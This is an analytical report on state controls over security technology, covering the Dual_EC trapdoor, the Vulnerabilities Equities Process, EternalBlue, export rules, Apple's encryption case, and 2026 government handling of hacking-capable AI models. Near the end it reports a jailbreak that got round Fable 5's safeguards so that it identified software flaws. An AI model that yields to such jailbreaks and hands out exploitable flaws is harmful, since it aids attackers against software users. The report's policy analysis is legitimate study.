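### The limits under the five tests

Most of the older limits were openly military controls. The 1994 policy allowed suspensions on grounds of national security and foreign policy, and the Kyl-Bingaman amendment explicitly protected Israel. The 1978 limit was secret, but officials did not defend it with a false safety reason. The exemption favoured intelligence and military agencies, which kept their own satellites and could still receive commercial images when others could not. Regulators also changed the limits when foreign supply changed, though in Israel's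 case they took more than eight years to do so.

The suspension of Ukraine's access was a different kind of control, because the government openly used access to images as leverage. The purchase of the Ikonos images is harder to judge. The exclusive contract kept the images from everyone else without requiring the Pentagon to justify a restriction, and a non-exclusive one would have met the Pentagon's own needs.

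The stated reason for the 2026 limits was the safety of troops and civilians, so on present evidence they are an openly military control. Some experts suspect a second motive. Lair guessed that officials were embarrassed by what images had revealed, and Bill Greer, who co-founded a non-profit satellite project, thought the aim was to restrict the public's view of the war. The breadth of the limits supports these suspicions, since a shorter delay or smaller areas would have dealt with much of the danger. The exemption also supports them, because the government could still see the damage that it was not reporting.

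The timing of Planet's first delay fits either motive, since it came days after both the deadly strike in Kuwait and the first reports on the school. Later changes fit the safety motive better. In October, *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options*, from the image reseller Apollo Mapping, reported that the restricted zones had shrunk significantly as tensions eased. If officials had mainly wanted to hide past damage, they would have had less reason to relax the limits then.

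Internal papers could settle the question, but none are public. The Pentagon and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, declined to answer questions about the requests. CJR reports that the government has never issued a formal shutter-control order, which would at least have required officials to define an area and a time period.

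## Weakened standards and stockpiled software flaws, 2001 to 2026

By the end of 2001 the US government had largely given up its open limits on civilian encryption. That November NIST approved the Advanced Encryption Standard as the successor to DES. Two Belgian cryptographers had designed the cipher, which won an open international competition. Its keys were at least 128 bits long, far too long for anyone to find by trying every possibility. But an eavesdropper can get around a strong cipher by guessing a poorly made key or breaking into the computer that holds the message. The NSA therefore promoted a flawed standard for making keys and kept some flaws in widely used software secret so that it could exploit them.

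### How the Dual_EC generator worked

Computers make encryption keys with random number generators, and anyone who can predict a generator's output can work out the keys. In 2006 NIST published a standard containing four generators. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual_EC), came from the NSA and was about a hundred times slower than the others.

Dual_EC uses an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding any two of them to get a third. A computer can quickly multiply a point by a huge number, which means adding the point to itself that many times. Nobody knows a practical way to go backwards and find the number from the result. The standard gave two points, P and Q, without explaining how anyone had chosen them. In each round the generator does the following:

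1. It starts with a secret number and uses it with P to compute a second secret number, r.
2. It multiplies Q by r. The horizontal coordinate of the resulting point is 256 bits long. The generator drops the first 16 bits and outputs the other 240.
3. It multiplies P by r. The horizontal coordinate of that point becomes the secret number for the next round.

An eavesdropper who sees the output knows most of r × Q, but needs r × P to predict what comes next. Normally there is no way to get from one to the other. But suppose that whoever chose the points picked a secret number e and set P equal to e × Q. That person can predict the generator's output:

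1. Try all 65,536 possible values of the missing 16 bits. About half of them give a point on the curve, and one of those points is r × Q.
2. Multiply each candidate by e. For the correct one, e × r × Q is the same as r × P, which gives the generator's next secret number.
3. Use each result to predict the next two bytes of output, and discard the candidates that get them wrong.

Ordinary numbers can illustrate the algebra. Let Q be 7 and e be 3, so that P is 21. If r is 4, the output is 28 and the next secret number is 84. Someone who knows e can multiply 28 by 3 to get 84 without learning r. With ordinary numbers, anyone could find e by dividing 21 by 7, but nobody can do the equivalent division on the curve.

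The attack needs only 32 bytes of the generator's output, according to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, a page by cryptographers who studied the affair. Many secure connections begin by sending random bytes unencrypted, then use the same generator to make their secret keys. An eavesdropper who knew the secret number e could calculate the keys from those public bytes.

### The warning and the disclosures

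Members of a banking standards group worried early on that whoever had generated the points might hold a trapdoor. Michael Wertheimer, then the NSA's research director, later acknowledged this in a passage that Asecuritysite's *Assange, Snowden and the Trap Door* (2019) quotes. In January 2005 two members of the committee applied for a patent that described the trapdoor and ways to neutralise it, according to an archived Wikipedia article, *Dual EC DRBG*. NIST published its standard the following year with the NSA's points in it. An appendix let users generate their own points, but a product needed the original ones to pass government certification.

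In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft publicly warned of the attack at a cryptography conference. They did not accuse anyone of planting the weakness, since they could not tell whether the generator's designer knew the secret number. NIST responded to press coverage by saying it had no evidence that anyone knew the number, and it kept the generator in the standard.

RSA Security, which the inventors of the RSA method founded, had made Dual_EC the default in its BSAFE software library in 2004, though few experts expected anyone to use something so slow and suspect. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a contract that included this choice. RSA denied knowingly weakening its product and said that the NSA had "a trusted role" at the time in strengthening encryption.

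In September 2013 the *Guardian*, the *New York Times* and ProPublica described the NSA's wider programme, called Bullrun, from documents that the former contractor Edward Snowden had leaked. The agency was spending about $250 million a year on a project to make commercial products easier to exploit, partly by influencing technical standards. The *Times* reported that internal memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness Shumow and Ferguson had found. NIST advised against using Dual_EC that month and removed it from the draft standard in April 2014. Wertheimer later called the NSA's failure to drop support for Dual_EC after the 2007 warning "regrettable", but did not admit that the agency held the secret number.

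Dual_EC resembled the arrangement in Lotus Notes because both let the holder of one secret number do what other eavesdroppers could not. NSA officials call such a weakness "NOBUS", short for "nobody but us". However, Lotus had announced its arrangement, while NIST presented Dual_EC as a way to protect data.

Dual_EC was a concealed-motive control by the five tests, and a clearer one than the 56-bit key. The NSA designed the generator and pushed for its adoption. Only the holder of the secret number could exploit its weakness, so the state exemption was built into the mathematics. The leaked memos described an intelligence purpose that officials had not mentioned. The generator stayed in the standard for six years after the public warning but was removed within months of the leak. Finally, with almost no extra work, the designers could have derived the points using a public procedure that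 ruled out a secret relation. The evidence is still incomplete because nobody has published the secret number or shown that the NSA used it to read a message.

Intruders also took advantage of the weakness. In December 2015 Juniper Networks, which makes firewalls, announced that it had found unauthorised code in its software. Juniper had used Dual_EC with its own point, which intruders replaced in 2012. Anyone who knew the secret behind the new point could probably decrypt private traffic passing through the firewalls. The intruders did not need the NSA's secret number, because Juniper's software already used a generator that allowed for such a secret.

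### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

An agency can use a zero-day to gain access without the help of a standards body, but keeping the flaw secret leaves everyone who uses the software exposed. The US government created the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) in 2010 to decide which flaws to disclose. According to Third Way's *To Patch or Not to Patch*, the VEP began as a mechanism inside the NSA and developed into a review by several agencies.

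The government's process for deciding whether to disclose software flaws stayed classified until April 2014, when Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known for two years about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that protects websites. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence denied this and revealed the process, which it said was "biased toward responsibly disclosing" flaws. It did not mention that the agencies had largely failed to follow the process for three years, as Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, described in Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. During that time, the NSA reviewed its own discoveries without input from the other agencies.

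The board includes the Defense Department, with the NSA and Cyber Command, as well as the CIA and the departments of Justice, Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Commerce and Energy. A flaw goes through these steps:

1. The agency that has the flaw describes it to the secretariat and recommends disclosing or withholding it. The NSA runs the secretariat, as Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes* notes.
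2. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day, and they have five days to say how either choice would affect their work.
3. The agencies try to agree, and vote if they cannot.
4. If they choose disclosure, the agency that submitted the flaw has seven business days to tell the manufacturer. If they choose to withhold it, they reconsider every year, or within a day of learning that somebody else is exploiting it.

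Agencies consider how widely people use the product, how easily others could find the flaw, how much damage an attack could do and whether users would install a fix. They weigh these factors against the flaw's value for spying, policing or military operations, and ask whether another method would work instead. They also consider the effect on American companies and relations with other countries. Under the White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), the revised charter, they should disclose a flaw unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it.

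An agency need not submit a flaw for review if it bought the flaw under a non-disclosure agreement or received it from a foreign government under an understanding with that government. The agency must tell the board's chair about such flaws, but the members do not vote on them. A seller who wants to sell the same flaw to several customers will ask for a non-disclosure agreement, so the exception for purchased flaws covers those that other buyers are especially likely to have.

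Officials have long said they disclose more than 90 per cent of the flaws they review. Agencies disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, the latest for which figures have been published, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. Of these, 29 were new and ten had come before the board in earlier years. The office did not publish the number withheld, and it could not say how many of the 39 manufacturers had fixed, because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information.

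If the 90 per cent figure held that year, agencies kept at most about four of the flaws they reviewed. This fits earlier estimates by Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University. In 2016 he surprised an audience of hackers by estimating that the NSA's whole stockpile numbered in the dozens (Fortune, 2016). Healey (2022) wrote that the number of zero-days the government kept each year was "probably only" in single digits. But the official percentage and the published total both exclude the exempted purchases. The ten older flaws also show that the government may have had at least a year to use a flaw before disclosing it.

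The review of software flaws became a mixed-motive control once the government revealed it. Officials acknowledge that withheld flaws serve intelligence and law enforcement, and the purpose of withholding them is to exempt the state. Outsiders still cannot apply the tests to a particular decision because they do not know which flaws the agencies kept or how each member voted.

### EternalBlue and WannaCry

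The process faced its hardest public test after a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA hacking tools in August 2016. The first batch included tools that exploited flaws in firewalls from Cisco, Juniper and Fortinet, which American companies and agencies relied on. Healey concluded that by keeping these flaws secret the NSA had probably not broken the president's policy directly but had almost certainly violated its intent.

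A more dangerous tool, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in the part of Microsoft Windows that shares files and printers across a network. An attacker could use it to run programs on another computer without a password or a click from the user. Former officials told the *Washington Post* that the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years and had discussed whether it was too dangerous to keep. One compared the intelligence it produced to fishing with dynamite. If their dates are right, the NSA knew of the flaw by early 2012, when, according to Daniel, the review by other agencies was not yet working.

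The NSA reportedly warned Microsoft after learning of the theft. The rest happened quickly:

1. On 14 March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for supported versions of Windows.
2. On 14 April the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue.
3. On 12 May, 59 days after the fix, criminals or spies released WannaCry. This program encrypted a computer's files and demanded $300 or more in bitcoin, while using EternalBlue to copy itself to other machines.

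WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries within days. In England it disrupted 80 of 236 National Health Service trusts, and the health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. A British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, slowed the attack by registering a web address that the program checked before running. The United States and Britain later blamed North Korea. In June, Russian military hackers also used EternalBlue in NotPetya, which spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion.

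The NSA was only one cause of these losses. Many victims had not installed a fix released two months earlier, and others used versions of Windows that Microsoft no longer supported. But if the NSA had disclosed the flaw earlier, victims would have had years rather than weeks to install a fix. The attackers would also have had to write their own tool instead of using EternalBlue, a reliable one that the NSA had spent years improving.

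EternalBlue does not fit neatly into any of the three kinds of control. Officials gave no false safety reason for withholding the flaw because they had not said that the NSA was withholding it. The concealment was more basic than with Dual_EC, since the public could not object to a decision it did not know about. The timing of the disclosure counts against the NSA on the fourth test. The flaw had endangered Windows users for years, but the agency reportedly told Microsoft only when it was about to lose control of its own tool.

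### The case for keeping some flaws

Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator when the 2017 charter appeared, had run the NSA's hacking unit. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017) quotes a post in which Joyce argued that the government needs some flaws to pursue "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked". A flaw may be the only way into the well-protected devices that foreign spies and terrorists use. Daniel had made a similar case in 2014, but added that a huge stockpile would not be in the national interest.

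Defenders also point out that rivals will not follow an American example. Since 2021, China has required companies to report newly discovered flaws to the government within 48 hours, which may give its hackers an early look at them. Uren (2025) describes an Atlantic Council report that argued the United States needs a stronger supply of exploits to stay competitive. Hacking can also be an alternative to weakening everyone's encryption. In 2014, Blaze, who had found the flaw in Clipper, and three colleagues argued that police should wiretap through existing flaws rather than demand new ones in every product. They also wanted police to report each flaw to the manufacturer as soon as they found it.

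Whether an agency should disclose a flaw depends largely on how often somebody else finds the same one. If this is rare, disclosure protects few people and the agency gives up a source. RAND researchers studied about 200 zero-days in 2017 and found that outsiders discovered about 5.7 per cent of them within a year, while the flaws lasted nearly seven years on average. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, also in 2017, used public records of flaws in browsers and phones and estimated a yearly rate of 15 to 20 per cent. RAND's data came from a private collection of working exploits, which is probably closer to what an intelligence agency keeps than the public records are. But even at RAND's lower rate, outsiders would find about a third of such flaws within seven years if the rate stayed constant.

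Neither figure covers theft, which is how North Korea obtained EternalBlue. An agency can judge correctly that nobody will rediscover a flaw and still have it stolen. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, told Zero Day that the government has no reliable way to estimate the damage. Even Microsoft often cannot tell which medical devices or bank machines contain its code.

Critics also object to who makes the decision. The board has no member from outside government, and it can change its policy without a new law. Willcockson's *Revamping the Vulnerabilities Equities Process* proposes a statute that makes disclosure the default. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden complained that the public cannot see how often offensive agencies outvote defensive ones. The objection to who decides is stronger than the objection to the stockpile's size. Healey's estimates suggest that agencies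 keep few flaws, but WannaCry and NotPetya showed how much damage one of them can do.

AI models that find flaws quickly could shrink the supply of exploits governments rely on. Healey and Daniel called for a new process for this reason in *After the Flood* (2026).

### Export controls on hacking tools

While agencies were collecting software flaws, governments began to restrict the sale of tools that exploit them. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 states that coordinates export controls on arms and sensitive technology, added "intrusion software" to its lists. Britain and France had proposed new controls after researchers found European spyware on the devices of dissidents in countries such as Bahrain. The members said publicly that surveillance and intelligence-gathering tools could harm international security under certain conditions.

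The definition of intrusion software covered software that avoids detection or defeats a device's protections, and that also extracts data or makes the device run instructions supplied from outside. The members controlled the systems that create, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They did not control the software itself, because victims would then break the law by carrying an infected laptop abroad.

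The US Commerce Department published a draft rule in May 2015. Companies would need a licence to send controlled items anywhere except Canada, and officials would presumptively refuse licences for items containing zero-day exploits. Security researchers objected that the rule would hinder defence:

- A researcher who reports a flaw often explains how to exploit it, so that the manufacturer can reproduce the problem. If the manufacturer is abroad, the explanation could need a licence.
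- Showing the same material to a foreign colleague in an American office could also count as an export. Google said it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences.
- Companies test their own networks with tools that work like an intruder's, and the definition did not depend on the user's purpose.

The licensing delays could have helped attackers, who would not apply for licences. In 2015 Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Japan because of uncertainty about the controls. The Commerce Department shelved the draft after receiving more than 260 comments, and the United States went back to the other Wassenaar members to renegotiate. Moussouris joined the American delegation. In December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged to disclose a flaw or respond to an attack.

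Government users received special treatment throughout. The 2015 draft provided for favourable review of sales to the governments of Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the closest US intelligence partners, and exempted some exports made for the US government. American agencies did not need a licence to buy from American companies. The Commerce Department published the final US rules in 2021 and put them into force in March 2022. They let companies export most controlled items without an individual licence, but generally not to government customers in countries such as China and Russia.

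Member governments had mixed motives for the intrusion controls. They did want to protect dissidents, and they openly discussed international security, but the rules also let each government decide which foreign states could buy hacking tools while its own agencies kept buying them. The 2015 draft was broader than its safety aim required, as the 2017 revision showed by exempting defensive work. Yet this looks more like poor drafting than a hidden attempt to weaken defenders, because officials withdrew the draft once researchers explained the problem. No internal paper has shown that an intelligence agency wanted the wider definition.

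Export licensing also protects dissidents only if the government granting the licence wants to protect them. The Italian spyware company Hacking Team held a broad export licence from its government in 2015, when leaked files revealed its sales to repressive states. Italy revoked the licence the next year.

### Advice to encrypt after Salt Typhoon

In late 2024, American officials began recommending the kind of encryption that the FBI had criticised for years. Hackers working for China, whom Microsoft called Salt Typhoon, had broken into several large US telephone companies. They copied call records, listened to the calls of some politicians and officials, and took information about court-ordered wiretaps.

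The telephone companies had wiretap systems because a 1994 law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, required them to keep their networks open to lawful interception. The Bush administration had begun planning the law in 1991. Three decades after it passed, a foreign intelligence service was inside those networks.

In December 2024 an official of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) told reporters that "encryption is your friend". CISA then advised senior officials and politicians to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging, which only the sender and recipient can read. An FBI official recommended "responsibly managed" encryption, the bureau's term for systems that can still give police access with a warrant. So the agencies agreed that ordinary calls and texts were unsafe, but disagreed on whether anyone besides the sender and recipient should be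 able to decrypt messages.

The advice was not a restriction, so the five tests do not apply to it directly, but it shows that the danger to the government's own communications had changed its view of encryption. A paper whose abstract appears in Schneier (2026), *End-to-End Encryption and “Going Dark”*, adds that US and European law now requires some security systems that depend on end-to-end encryption. A government that limits this encryption generally would therefore weaken systems it has told its own agencies to use.

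### The British demand to Apple

Within weeks of CISA's advice, the British government ordered Apple to keep a way to read its customers' encrypted backups. The order concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature of Apple's iCloud storage service. The feature creates encryption keys on the customer's devices, so Apple does not have them and cannot decrypt the data even when it receives a warrant.

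The Home Secretary used section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, under which a minister can give a company a "technical capability notice". The notice requires the company to maintain the ability to carry out future warrants, which can include the ability to remove its own encryption. It does not itself authorise anyone to read a particular person's data. *How the Government Lost Control of Neither Confirm Nor Deny*, by the legal scholars Keenan and Basri (2026), explains that the company may ask for a review and appeal to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court for surveillance cases. But the company may not reveal that the notice exists without the minister's permission.

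The *Washington Post* revealed the order in February 2025 and reported that it covered users worldwide. Apple then withdrew Advanced Data Protection from Britain instead of building a way around the feature's encryption, and appealed against the order. British customers who had not already turned the feature on could no longer use it to protect their data from thieves and foreign spies as well as the police.

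For almost two years officials would neither confirm nor deny the notice. President Trump said the demand was like something one hears about with China, and in August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. On 1 October the *Financial Times* reported that Britain had issued a new order in September. The new order applied only to British users, according to *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026). The tribunal dismissed Apple's first case because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought another in July 2026.

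The tribunal's three judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), confirmed on 19 November that the Home Secretary had given Apple a notice. The government had argued that confirming even this would damage national security. The judges noted that newspapers had reported the notice, citing Home Office sources, and that two members of Congress had written in a letter that Britain had let Apple brief the US vice president and attorney general about the matter, but not Congress. Keenan and Basri call the judgment the first in which a British court has gone against the government's wishes and publicly confirmed a specific surveillance order.

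*UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) quotes a government spokesperson who defended the notice on public-safety grounds after the ruling. The spokesperson said that terrorists, child abusers and organised criminals could not be allowed to operate "beyond the reach of the law". A judge can authorise a search of a criminal's home or car, the spokesperson argued, and online data should be no different. The spokesperson also said the notice only required Apple to maintain help that it had given police and intelligence agencies for years.

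This argument is strongest for suspects whose phones the police cannot open, because an iCloud backup may contain the same messages and photographs. But unlike a house search, which affects one house, removing the feature makes every British customer's backup easier to steal. The paper on "going dark" describes a related difficulty, the "least trusted country problem", in which other governments can demand the same access once a company can decrypt data for one. Limiting the order to British users reduces the danger to people elsewhere but does not stop another government from asking Apple for a similar arrangement.

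On present evidence the demand is a mixed-motive control, even though the government kept the order itself secret. The 2016 Act openly serves both policing and intelligence, and the spokesperson mentioned both. The Home Office's notice restricts Apple's customers but leaves the government free to protect its own communications. The Home Office narrowed its demand from worldwide access to British users after American pressure, not after any known change in crime, so the original order was probably broader than public safety in Britain required. The same Act also gives the police a narrower option, a warrant to hack a suspect's device, though this can be slow and may fail.

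The government's internal reasons remain secret, and the judges put some details in private and closed judgments. They did not decide whether the notice was lawful, and a hearing on that question should take place in the first half of 2027.

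## AI models that can hack: who was refused and who was served, April to December 2026

Intelligence agencies have usually had to buy zero-days or find them by hand. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of them. Over the next eight months the US government went from testing such models by voluntary agreement to reportedly blocking some of them in secret. The NSA had Mythos within weeks of the announcement, but the agency that helps hospitals and power companies defend themselves did not get it until June.

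### How Anthropic and OpenAI chose their users

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview on its own initiative. In the system card, the technical report that accompanies a new model, Anthropic explained that it did not offer the model to everyone because of a large jump in the model's abilities. Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of expert-level hacking puzzles and was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

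Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic instead gave the model to organisations that could repair widely used software before attackers had a similar model. Its page *Project Glasswing* lists eleven partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits. On the day of the announcement, a small group from a private online forum gained access to the model without permission.

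OpenAI relied more on identity checks than on a list of partners. On 14 April it announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it would extend its programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. Users who proved they worked in computer security could move up through several tiers. Those at the top could apply for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version that refused fewer security requests and could examine compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI wrote that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

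A short list of approved users is easier to police, but it favours large companies. Identity checks let in a small hospital's only security engineer, and perhaps also an attacker with a convincing false identity. As a compromise, OpenAI first released GPT-5.4-Cyber to a limited group of vetted security companies and researchers.

### The NSA's early access

Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026) on 19 April that the NSA was among the organisations that had the model but that Anthropic had not named. Its British counterparts also had the model, through the UK AI Security Institute. Two days later, Axios reported in a second *Scoop* (2026) that CISA, the main US civilian cyber defence agency, did not have it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian testing centre in the Commerce Department, was reportedly testing it.

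CISA got full access to Mythos Preview only around the second week of June, about seven weeks after the first report of the NSA's use. Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026) reported that the White House had still not told the agency clearly how to use the model. By July, CISA was using it to scan government software for flaws that spies or criminals could exploit, according to three people cited in Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic's Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026).

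The delay may not have been a deliberate attempt to keep CISA out. Anthropic had briefed the agency on the model in April, and the White House was negotiating wider access for civilian departments. CISA was also poorly placed to make any request quickly. It had lost more than a third of its staff, and President Trump had proposed cutting as much as $707 million from its next budget. Former officials feared it could no longer help utilities and banks prepare for AI-driven attacks, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). Whatever the cause, an agency that exploits flaws had the model well before CISA, whose main job is to get them fixed.

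The White House also tried to limit the number of other users. In late April it told Anthropic that it opposed adding about 70 companies to the original 50 or so. One reason was the danger of misuse. The other, which had nothing to do with attackers, was that Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing the government's own use. The Decoder, in *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that David Sacks, an adviser on AI, was among the officials who shared the concern about computing power. The objection delayed the expansion at most, since by June about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries had access.

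### What the NSA did with it

In early June the *Financial Times* reported that the NSA was using Mythos for "offensive cyber operations" (summarised in Tom's Hardware, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*). The newspaper said about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency, helping it use the model and adapt it for specialised tasks. Its sources expected Mythos to be useful for getting into the networks of countries such as China and Iran, but did not know whether the engineers had helped with any live operation.

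A more cautious *New York Times* account from August described the NSA's use as experimental, with the agency testing the defences of US military networks and evaluating how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. In both accounts, the NSA was interested in attack as well as defence, but neither establishes whether it had yet used the model to break into anything.

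Officials had a reasonable case for giving intelligence agencies early access. Rival states would use such models as soon as they could get them, and an agency that had never used one could not judge the danger. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access, according to Defense One's *'It would be insane' for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). Himes also wanted the Commerce Department to have a role in AI policy.

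The NSA's interest in the model still conflicts with the purpose of Project Glasswing. Partner companies normally fix the flaws they find using Mythos, and each fix can close a way into a foreign network that the NSA was using or might have used. If the NSA finds a flaw itself, officials decide through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process whether to report it or keep it for spying. This conflict gives the NSA a reason to prefer fewer partners, though no public evidence shows that it affected the White House's objection to adding more.

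### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which had blacklisted Anthropic a few weeks before Axios reported that the agency was using Mythos. In January 2026 the department and Anthropic were negotiating a $200 million contract. The department wanted to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. The talks failed, and in March the department declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". The label put an American company in the same category as the Chinese telecommunications equipment makers Huawei and ZTE.

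The designation barred Anthropic from Pentagon contracts but let it work with the rest of the government while it challenged the decision in court. One official told Axios that every agency except the Pentagon wanted Anthropic's models (*Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, 2026). Another accused the company of using "fear tactics" about hacking to win friends in government.

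By late May, Anthropic and the government were finishing a classified contract to let the NSA keep its access, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The contract left out the demand for "any lawful use" and prohibited using the model on Americans' data. The Pentagon had refused similar terms, among others, but the White House wanted to use these as a model for other companies. The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic therefore looks more like the result of a dispute over who sets the terms than a judgment that its software was too dangerous to use.

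Courts have disagreed about the government's two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, which were made under different laws. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other, made by the Pentagon, by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

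The majority's concern is real, because an army that relies on a model running on a company's servers can lose access overnight. Part of the NSA lost a model that way in June, though the government's own order caused it.

### The executive order of 2 June

The Trump administration had promised to remove burdens on AI companies, so its order on hacking-capable models relied on cooperation. The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). President Trump gave the NSA, CISA and the Treasury 60 days to set up the following procedure:

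1. The agencies develop classified tests of how well an AI model can hack.
2. The NSA's director, after consulting CISA and White House officials, decides what makes a model a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer of such a model may give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it.
4. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get early access next.

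The order explicitly ruled out requiring a licence or approval to release a model. A May draft would have given the government up to 90 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days.

Much of the order was about defence. It directed CISA to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the covered models where appropriate. It also created a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury with the NSA and CISA, where companies could voluntarily coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. The clearinghouse could prevent a lot of duplicated work, but it could also give the NSA early notice of unfixed flaws. The order did not address whether the agency could exploit those flaws before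 they were fixed.

The law firm Ropes & Gray called the choice of the NSA significant because an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian body such as NIST, would decide which commercial models counted as dangerous. Because the tests were secret, developers might not know in advance whether their models would qualify, and nobody outside government could comment on the tests. The firm also expected that companies could come to feel obliged to join, even though the arrangement was voluntary. Foreign developers had a further reason to hesitate, because they would be handing their models to an American spy agency.

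Few civilian bodies could have done the work as well as the NSA, which knows more about hacking than any of them. But CAISI had some experience. In May it had signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, and the companies could supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Its public role may have been shrinking, however. On 26 June the Office of Senator Budd (2026) sent two White House officials a letter about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its test results.

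### The export directive of 12 June

Ten days after the order disclaimed any licensing of AI models, the Commerce Department required a licence for two of them. Anthropic had released both on 9 June, Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners. They shared an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards meant to block dangerous requests. For example, it usually passed questions about computer security to an older, weaker model.

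Events then moved quickly:

1. Researchers at Amazon reported a "jailbreak", meaning a way around a model's safeguards, that led Fable 5 to identify some software flaws. The government learned of the report.
2. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. It needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.
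3. On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. More than 100 US companies and federal agencies were in this group, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.
4. On 30 June the department withdrew the controls, as Digital Policy Alert recorded in *Commerce Department terminated export controls*. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its foreign partners.

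The Commerce Department cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown examined in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first was the 2018 export-control statute, which lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation that lets it tell a company privately that it needs a licence, if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

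The letter used both grounds in new ways. Earlier rules had tried to control a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model and that a thief could copy, but the letter appeared to control the model itself. It also treated use over the internet as an export, although the Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that it was not. Its reasoning was that a customer who uses a program on a company's server sends requests and receives answers, but never gets a copy of the program or its source code. All three opinions were still on the department's website. Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it did not yet have that power.

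Mayer Brown thought the models' reported abilities gave officials factual grounds to worry about foreign intelligence services, but it knew of no precedent for requiring a licence for every foreigner in the world because of that worry. An American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority.

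### Whether the danger justified the directive

Officials feared that hostile users could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use its hacking abilities. Developments Today's *Government Pressure Meets the Limits of Model Security* reports that they also accused Anthropic of releasing the model without waiting for the new clearinghouse to review it, and that one said the company had known a jailbreak was possible. The complaint about the clearinghouse was weak because the government had not finished setting up the review. The fear of a jailbreak was better founded, since Anthropic agreed that no company could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks.

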